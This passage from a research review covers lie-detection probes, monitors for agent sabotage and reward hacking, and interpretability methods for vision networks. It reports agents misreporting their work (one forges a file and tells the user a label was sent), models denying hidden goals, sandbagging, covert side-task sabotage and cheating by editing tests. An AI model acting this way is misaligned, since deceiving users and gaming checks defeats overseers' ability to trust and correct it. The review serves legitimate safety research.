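Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test with six scenarios, covering both models trained to lie and models told to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed close to chance in many settings. They report the same for an older detector, which asks the model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.

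Natarajan and colleagues tested whether better training prompts would help. They trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three choices explained more than 3%. They then wrote 23 pairs of prompts, 16 aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and seven at behaviour that isn't deceptive. For each of ten test datasets, they compared the best of these probes with one trained on the original prompts. Three of the datasets below come from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe:

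| Test dataset | AUROC, original prompts | AUROC, best targeted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |

These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data they reported results on. The best of 23 probes would usually beat a single baseline by luck alone. The largest gain also starts from a probe that did worse than chance, and reversing its scores would have raised its AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves provide stronger evidence, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the honest responses from the deceptive ones, but a probe trained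 using generic instructions to be deceptive didn't learn to find it. Natarajan and colleagues recommend a specialised probe for each threat instead of one universal detector.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how changes in writing style affect deception probes. He asked four Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, telling them once to be honest and once to give false answers. Probes on the last token's activation reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. Kumar then told the models to write in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a child. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, which is no better than guessing.

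Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.983. Kumar concludes that the failure came from narrow training data. But the new probe also read a different layer, 34 instead of 27, and his own results suggest that this made more difference. On the four styles he held back, the averages were:

| Probe on the 27B model | Mean AUROC on the four held-out styles |
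|---|---|
| Layer 27, ordinary training data | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, ordinary training data | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, four styles added | 0.983 |

So training on data with too little variety was a mistake, but choosing a layer based on ordinary text was a bigger one. Kumar also suggests that probes trained in the standard way become more fragile as models grow, but this result weakens that claim. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models that had been told to lie and found instead that all four of their detectors did better on more capable models.

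In 29% to 41% of the cases where Kumar told a model to give a false answer, it gave the correct one. The probes detected these failed lies almost as well as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively in the 27B model. They were therefore detecting the instruction to deceive, or an intention that resulted from it, and not whether the answer was false. The probes could still warn that a model is operating under deceptive instructions, but these results are weak evidence that they would detect a model that lies without being told to.

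### Agents that misreport their work

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for lies that models told without being asked to. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, then added pressure, such as a corrupted file, a limit on searches or a conflicting order from someone in authority. One agent had to forward a return label to a friend but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

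A language model checked each report against the record of what the agent had seen and done. Among the cases it could decide, it classified 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports as misleading, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5. It did not assess whether the agents intended to mislead.

The researchers used these judgements to train probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. They tested the probe for false claims on 332 real transcripts, only 37 of which contained a false claim. Its AUROC was 0.979, but when its threshold flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the transcripts with false claims, or about seven. Its recall was 56.8% at a 2% false-positive rate and 100% at 5%.

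This experiment can't show whether an agent knew it was lying. The researchers didn't have the agents' own activations, so they ran the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations. The probes could therefore detect only what another model could pick up from the text. This is a practical way to monitor a model whose activations are unavailable, but it loses the main advantage probes have over reading the transcript.

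### Which statements are lies

These experiments depend on correct labels. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. By this they mean systematic attempts to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome.

A deceptive act may involve no strategy. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, and a dog may whine at the door because it has learned that this gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned a response to the name. To test whether its deception is strategic, researchers would need to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief.

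Role-play also makes lying hard to identify, because an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether a facility is secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

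A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, simply asking a model to stop role-playing almost always got it to drop the characters in MASK. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, anyone who labelled Gemini's claim to be Qwen as a lie would be training a probe on an honest statement.

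Even a well-designed test can make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. An early version of one Liars' Bench scenario asked a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help the user make a bioweapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. When a model that knew the answer chose the wrong letter, it seemed to be lying to prevent harm. But Gemma 3 27B often added that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which would be odd if it were trying to deceive the user. It may have been looking for a way to refuse while still answering with a letter.

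A model's written reasoning can resolve some of these cases, because a written plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But a test set built this way contains only lies that the model planned in writing, so it can't show that a probe would catch others. More generally, Cooney and colleagues note that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Any set of confirmed lies will therefore leave out the lies that nobody can confirm.

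### Detecting knowing falsehoods instead

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to avoid many of these problems by detecting knowing falsehoods. Formally, let r be the model's final response, S the set of statements it asserts, and C everything that came before it, including the model's written reasoning. The response contains a knowing falsehood if

Bel(not s | C) for at least one s in S

where Bel means that the model believes the claim in that context. They call a falsehood contextual if C itself contains clear evidence against the statement, and introspective if a reader would need to know more about the model. Their training data consists of contextual falsehoods, because the same label then works for any competent model.

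This removes the need to decide whether a lie was strategic. But Smith and colleagues had already considered targeting known falsehoods, and argued that it would raise similar versions of their three problems. A model can learn to produce a false statement as a reflex. It isn't clear whether a character's false line counts as the model's assertion. And a model might believe something in a neutral setting but not in the prompt that produces the supposed lie.

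The reply mostly succeeds for contextual falsehoods. If a tool has just reported a failed test and the model says that the test passed, it seems reasonable to assume that a capable model knows its statement is false, although it might have misread a long transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong. They got this figure by having another language model apply a similar definition to the transcripts, so it shows that the labels are consistent with the text but doesn't establish what the model under test believed. Role-play also remains a problem, because some of their examples come from deception games and disreputable characters.

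It works less well for introspective falsehoods, where researchers have to infer the belief from how the model behaves elsewhere or how they trained it. One of the study's tests infers the belief fairly convincingly. The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that sometimes changed its answer. They asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and the probe had to tell which "Yes" answers were false. Their largest probe, the axial probe, was almost perfect for all the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, even with the written reasoning removed. However, simply comparing the probabilities that the model gave to answering "Yes" and "No" was also almost perfect.

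Another test used politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models sometimes repeat government positions and sometimes answer truthfully. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A different language model judged the answers, and the researchers left out those it labelled with low confidence, which made the test easier.

### The dispute over hidden goals

The hardest lies to label are denials of a hidden goal, and two studies in 2026 reached different conclusions about whether probes can detect them. In the earlier study, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might now believe it, or might produce the words without any sense that they are false.

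They therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models, covering seven behaviours. Some fabricate citations or underperform in maths, and others act as though they know the user's gender. Each model reasons openly about its secret in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no sign of the belief.

To check that the beliefs weren't limited to the training examples, they gave some of the models new tasks in which the secret mattered indirectly. For instance, a model that believes the user is a woman might use feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. The gender models used their trained belief in 60% of these tasks for one base model and 78% for the other. On 94% of new problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. This is better evidence of belief than there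 was for earlier model organisms, but it doesn't show what the model believes when it denies the secret.

The researchers compared three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. One was the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Another was their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The last was the older method that asks unrelated questions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The medians were:

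| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. But part of the failure came from the thresholds, which the researchers set using ordinary requests rather than questions about hidden goals. Both probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a detector that never flags anything. Their AUROC was 0.75, so their scores still contained some information about which denials were false.

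A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favoured this model because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

They also checked the gender models by putting the secret in the system prompt instead of training it in. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was then 0.85, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe stayed near chance. It therefore seems that the effects of training had made the Did-You-Lie probe less accurate, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe is poor at detecting this kind of lie in general.

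Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same model organisms in October 2026, along with one they had built to promote a fictional cloud provider. They asked each model about a goal it had and about goals it didn't have, so that its false denials would be similar to its true ones. Their axial probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the gender models, and 0.63 on the model that underperforms in maths.

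This is a clear improvement on the earlier study, but the cause isn't obvious. The new probes had far more varied training data, read several layers and used the contrast between the answers "Yes" and "No". The researchers also kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and the honest denials it had not flagged, which could make the remaining cases easier to tell apart.

The models' own answer probabilities worked just as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The models denied their goals in words, but they assigned more probability to admitting a lie when they had one to admit. These lies are therefore easier to detect than the earlier study suggested, but the result doesn't show that detecting them requires a probe.

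Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence that the maths model may not believe it has the hidden goal when simply asked about it, and they argue that this, rather than a flaw in the probe, explains the weak result. AUROC rose to 0.93 when they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation. They made a similar argument about the cloud model's denials to free users, whom it serves normally.

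They may be right, but the example in the conversation also gives the probe evidence of the behaviour that is visible in the transcript. By their own definition, this makes the denial closer to a contextual falsehood. The higher score therefore can't show that the probe would have detected the belief without the example, or that the belief was absent before. Smith and colleagues described this problem, and researchers still can't tell whether the probe or the label is wrong by looking for knowing falsehoods instead of deception.

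### Sabotage and black-box monitors

Sabotage by an agent is easier to label because it leaves a record of actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two sets of simulated computer tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs the agent had only its ordinary assignment, and in others it also had a secret side task. A language model marked the step where the agent started working on the side task. The detectors had to flag that step and all later ones, but not the earlier steps or any step in the runs without a side task.

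After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They again used the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". They compared this with black-box monitors, which were language models that read the transcript and rated how suspicious each step was from 0 to 100. The monitors were given the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt.

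| | Best probe, AUROC | Best black-box monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The differences in AUROC were small, but detection rates differed more when few false alarms were allowed. At a 1% false-positive rate, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The best probes also outperformed the agent's own answer probabilities, which they did not do in the hidden-goal test. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the largest amount tested. Probe architecture mattered mainly for Kimi K3, where probes that combine many tokens and layers reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for simple linear probes.

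This is the best evidence so far that a probe can compete with a monitor that reads the transcript, but the comparison has some limits. Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than monitors based on the best open models because the companies' systems blocked many requests, so they might do better without the blocking. The study didn't include monitors that read the chain of thought, because the researchers wanted to prepare for models whose reasoning is no longer informative. They also set each threshold using the same honest steps on which they measured false alarms, which a company couldn't do before deployment.

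As Kumar's experiment suggests, the probes may also be detecting the secret instruction and not the sabotage. An agent told to sabotage presumably represents that instruction, whereas a monitor that can't see the system prompt has to work from the actions alone. Including earlier steps from the same runs helps here, because the agent already had its instructions by then, so a probe that detected only the instructions would flag those steps too. In one example the researchers show, the score crosses the threshold just as the side task begins. Still, all the agents that committed sabotage in these tests had been instructed to do so.

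### States that come before reward hacking

Most of these probes are used to find evidence of a lie or a harmful action. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a state that makes reward hacking more likely. People sometimes cheat when they are falling short of a goal, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models do something similar.

The researchers had three models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, with some going well and others badly. None of the stories involved cheating, and the researchers told the models not to use emotional words or say outright how the task was going. The difference between the average activations for the two groups of stories is a direction they call "task badness". As a check, they told a model how many times its fix had failed a test and how many seconds the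 test had taken, varying both numbers. The task badness reading rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

Next, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task that it couldn't complete honestly because the tests contradicted each other. In runs where it cheated, usually by editing the tests, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation vector's length over the ten turns before the cheating, then fell sharply afterwards. The size of the rise separated 48 runs with cheating from 48 without it, with an AUROC of 0.77.

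That is too low for a reliable alarm, and the model didn't cheat at any fixed level of task badness. In 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level seen just before cheating in the other runs. The researchers suggest monitoring how task badness changes within a run, but even this didn't work in GPT-OSS-20B. In that model, task badness was higher when the model was failing than when it was succeeding, but it didn't distinguish the runs where the model would cheat from those where it would fail honestly.

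Steering gave stronger evidence that the state affects behaviour. On one task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time without steering. The researchers subtracted different directions from its activations, each with a size equal to a quarter of the length of the activation vector:

| Direction subtracted | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
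| Task badness | 39% |

A random direction had no effect. With the task badness direction subtracted, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but kept trying honest solutions for longer. On another task, adding the task badness direction raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%.

Doubling the amount subtracted eliminated the cheating on the first task, but it did so by making the model worse at detecting its own failures. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed when it had just been shown that the test failed. A developer who looked only at the rate of cheating would have thought this was the best result. Checking whether the model could still solve a version of the task with consistent tests didn't reveal the problem either, because it succeeded every time.

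Subtracting task badness also reduced cheating in GPT-OSS, from 18.7% to 4.0%, even though readings of the same direction couldn't predict which runs the model would cheat in. In Gemma, it reduced cheating on the impossible coding task from 42% to 20%. It had no effect on another task where the instructions didn't make clear whether looking at a competitor's work was forbidden.

The steering experiments probably overstate how much task badness matters in normal use, because the researchers raised or lowered it in Qwen by about ten times its natural rise before cheating. Probes trained on examples of reward hacking may be better at detecting it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which such probes caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought missed.

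### Cost and long inputs in production

Companies have more experience with probes that detect misuse by people than with probes that detect deception by models. The cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues built at Google DeepMind took very little compute to run, but some designs raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defends against prompts that get around a model's safety training. It combines activations from several layers and, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues, updates its score as the text streams in.

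Probes for deception should need as little compute as probes for misuse, but they might be less accurate. People can usually label requests for help with an attack from the text alone, without knowing what the model believes. The person making the request may try to disguise it, but the model being monitored isn't trying to hide anything.

Long inputs are a problem for both. In BashArena, where the runs are long, a general question about unrequested actions produced too many false alarms, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked specifically whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task. That helps only if the developers already know which kind of failure to ask about. The false-alarm rate also has to be much lower for an agent than for a chatbot that gives one answer. At 1% per step, an honest agent that takes 100 steps would set off an average of about one false alarm per run.

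## Pictures of what vision networks respond to

Unlike probing, visualisation doesn't require researchers to name a failure in advance. Many of its methods come from work on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a category such as "horse" or "wok". Images suit visualisation because a person can usually see at once whether a network is responding to the horse or to something else in the photograph.

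### Optimising an image to activate a neuron

Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain how to do this for GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The network's parameters stay fixed, and an algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image that starts as random noise. At each step, it calculates how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

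x ← x + η ∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is the image, a(x) is the activation, and ∇ₓ is the gradient, a list of how fast the quantity in brackets changes with each pixel. η sets the size of each step, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose a neuron computes the brightness of one pixel minus the brightness of the pixel to its right. Without the penalty, the gradient is (1, −1), so every step brightens the left pixel and darkens the right one. The result is a sharp edge, which is what the neuron detects.

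Neurons in these networks repeat the same calculation at many positions in the image, and researchers call the resulting grid of activations a channel. Olah and colleagues made most of their images by maximising a whole channel. To visualise a category such as "dog", they maximised the classifier's raw score for it. Maximising the probability gives worse images, perhaps because the easiest way to raise it is to remove evidence for the other categories.

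Without the penalty, the method mostly produces noise. For example, a neuron might have activation e + 3n, where e measures how much the image resembles an ear and n measures the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern. Photographs contain almost no such pattern, so the neuron detects ears in them. But the algorithm raises the activation three times as much by adding a unit of checkerboard as by adding a unit of ear, so the checkerboard dominates the image. Subtracting a penalty of 4n changes the objective to e − n, and the algorithm then removes the checkerboard and draws an ear.

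Researchers mainly use three kinds of restriction, or regularisation. They can penalise fine detail, although this also discourages real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also search only among images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate. This last method produces the most realistic images, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

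The strongest restriction is to skip optimisation and pick the real photographs that activate the neuron most. These photographs may mislead if two things usually appear together, whereas optimisation can help show which of them causes the activation.

A single optimised image can also mislead. One neuron's image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly detected the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated the neuron, which supported this interpretation. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single name would fit it.

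### Marking the pixels behind a decision

A saliency map concerns a single decision, and marks which parts of an image most affected the output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the main methods. In this table, S is the classifier's score for a category:

| Method | How it scores the image |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The rate at which S changes with each pixel, ∂S/∂x |
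| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on a straight path from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by the difference between them |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels |
| Grad-CAM | The gradient of S with respect to the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map |
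| SmoothGrad | The average map over many noisy copies of the image |

Integrated gradients corrects for an effect called saturation. Suppose S increases by the same amount as a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays constant. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is 0, so the pixel wrongly appears not to matter. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, which is the pixel's full contribution to the score.

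Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score and divides it among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, those inputs receive 6 and 2. The pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

### A tag on the horse photographs

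Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied relevance propagation to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses accurately. The neural network's relevance maps marked the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

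The researchers then tested whether the tag affected the classification. Removing it greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" and barely changed the neural network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The classifier had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what its developers intended it to use. Researchers also call relying on such a cue Clever Hans behaviour. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces, and he couldn't answer without seeing them.

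The high test accuracy hadn't revealed the shortcut, and nobody had noticed the tag because people rarely look through a whole dataset. Inspecting maps one at a time doesn't scale, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method to group them. They compute a map for every image in a category, shrink the maps to the same size and cluster similar ones together. They then analyse the clusters' mathematical structure for signs of several clearly separate groups, and a person inspects any they find.

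For horses, the method found four groups of maps, which marked a horse and rider, a tag in a portrait-format photograph, a tag in a landscape-format photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The researchers already knew about the tag, so the result mainly showed that clustering could recover a known shortcut.

The aeroplane category is better evidence that clustering can find something new. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was usually plain blue. The clusters showed that the network was using the padding to recognise aeroplanes. People had already inspected maps for all 20 categories without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

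They also examined a network that outscored humans at an Atari pinball game. Late in training, its maps stopped marking the flippers, so the researchers watched the games where this happened. The network was nudging the virtual table to make the ball roll endlessly back and forth over a high-scoring switch. On a real table, that much nudging would end the turn. Nobody could have told this from skilful play by the score alone, although anyone who watched the games might have noticed it without a map.

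### Laying out a network's activations as an atlas

Both methods so far display one neuron or one image at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, tried to display everything a layer of GoogLeNet had learned to represent. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activation at one random position in each. An algorithm then placed the million activation vectors on a plane, keeping similar ones close together. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and used feature visualisation to draw an image for each average. The atlas of one middle layer had regions of animal heads, fur, beaches, text and fruit.

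They labelled each cell with the categories it supports. They estimated the effect of an activation h on a category's score S as h · ∇S, the activation multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with it. This is only an approximation when there are further layers between the activation and the output. By plotting the cells that matter most for either of two categories, they could see what the network used to distinguish the two.

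In a comparison between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", one image on the scuba side was round and metallic, and also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to use the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. In another comparison, between "grey whale" and "great white shark", a detector on the shark side also supported "baseball", probably because red stitching on a white ball resembles a shark's teeth and mouth.

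The researchers then tested predictions based on these comparisons. When they added a small picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the top answer became "great white shark". As they enlarged the baseball, the answer became "baseball". They also used noodles to push a "frying pan" towards "wok", although this worked less well. Across ten added pictures, each tested on 1,000 photographs, the answer changed to the predicted category about 40% of the time, or about half the time when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also compared the pictures with patches of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come just from covering part of the photograph.

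Carter and colleagues chose which categories to compare, but they say the atlas revealed these confusions "before we knew to look for them". The atlas therefore produced new hypotheses, which the pasted pictures confirmed. However, the researchers selected their examples and tested only one model, and other comparisons revealed no such weakness. Attackers can also fool classifiers much more reliably by optimising a patch directly.

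An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it would probably miss a response to a rare trigger. Averaging can hide differences within a cell, and the layout depends on settings the researchers choose. Two similar models can have atlases that look too different to compare, which makes it hard to check what changed after further training.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

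CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and text, has a different kind of shortcut. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) found CLIP neurons that respond to the same concept in different forms. One responds to pictures of Spider-Man and also to an image of the word "spider".

If a written word can activate the same neuron as the object it names, adding the word to a photograph might make CLIP misclassify it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when someone attached a handwritten "iPod" note to it. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activated a neuron related to finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

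OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes this as a type of attack that probably hadn't appeared in earlier systems. Anyone could have discovered it by sticking labels on objects, but studying the neurons showed why it worked. It also suggested that symbols such as dollar signs might work as well as words.

### A game agent that ignored the coin

The failures described so far are classification mistakes. When the network controls an agent, there is also the question of what the agent is trying to achieve. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid hazards to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent's network outputs a policy, which is the probability of each action, and a value, which is an estimate of how likely the agent is to get the coin.

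Ordinary feature visualisation produced only clouds of colour on this network, whatever adjustments the researchers tried. So they used real frames from the game and applied integrated gradients to a middle layer to see which of its features raised or lowered the value. The features appeared to detect coins, circular saws, moving enemies and other objects. Coins usually raised the value, and hazards lowered it.

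To find mistakes without starting from a particular failure, the researchers searched for moments when the outcome differed sharply from the network's estimate. At one such moment, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

To test whether they had understood the features, they edited the network's weights to remove its response to saws or to enemies moving left. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

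| Version | Hit a saw | Hit an enemy moving left | Hit an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly had the predicted effects, which is good evidence that the features had roughly the right names. But the network hit invisible saws much more often than it hit visible ones when it lacked the saw feature, so it must have had other ways to detect them.

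However, the analysis did not reveal what the agent was pursuing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then placed the coin randomly. The agents still avoided hazards skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and define it as occurring when an agent earns a low reward in a new environment while

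p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

holds on average, where τ is the agent's sequence of states and actions. The left side is the probability of that behaviour if the agent were pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability under policies that weren't optimised for anything. The agent is therefore acting competently towards a goal, but not the one its developers trained it for.

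This is easy to miss, because an agent that ignores the coin can still run into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The authors thought it plausible that the standard agent was just better at avoiding hazards.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, then tested the model that Hilton and colleagues had published. It also ignored the coin. When they applied the same visualisation tools to levels with a moved coin, the coin generally no longer raised the value. During one run, the value reacted far more strongly to the approaching wall at the end of the level.

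The original pictures may still have been accurate. In normal levels, a coin always appears near the final wall, so a network can use either one to estimate its chance of success. Hilton and colleagues had used this correlation to explain why some contributions had an unexpected sign. If success becomes 2% more likely when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same total whenever the coin and wall appear together, so a map of those levels can't show what the agent will do when they are apart. The value estimate is also separate from the policy, and the agent doesn't use it directly to choose actions.

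In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. But he noted that his team had trained it on a slightly different version of the game, so moving the coin wasn't the only change. He also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the modified levels both to choose which features to display and to measure their effects, so the coin feature might still have had a small effect without being selected. These objections concern why the maps changed, not whether the agent ignored the coin.

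### A maze agent with more than one goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent tended to go to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these networks, trained with cheese only in the five-by-five area in that corner, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They knew about the failure from the start, so their work tests whether visualisation can explain a known failure, not whether it can discover a new one.

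First, they recorded whether the agent chose the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% from always guessing the cheese. The agent tended to go for the cheese when it was nearby, even after accounting for the number of steps to reach it. This suggests that the agent has at least two goals and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues.

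The researchers then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They moved the cheese and picked out by eye 11 channels where the high values moved with it.

To check this, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. Activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly information about the cheese's location, but also something else.

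They could redirect the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, they measured how likely the agent was to take each step towards a chosen square, averaged over all the squares. The result was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving real cheese worked better than either, so they concluded that the network had other mechanisms for finding cheese that they hadn't identified.

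Mini and colleagues therefore explained part of the failure much better than behaviour alone could. But they identified channels only for the intended goal, the cheese, and not for the unintended one, the corner. If they had never tested the agent elsewhere, the pictures might have reassured them. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up study of an agent that collects keys and a gem, says the most important next step is to replicate such findings in other environments and networks.

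### Checking whether a map depends on the network

In most of these cases, an experiment confirmed what a picture had suggested. Such experiments are important because a saliency map can look convincing without depending much on the network. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back. This erases everything the network has learned, so a map that describes its decisions should change completely.

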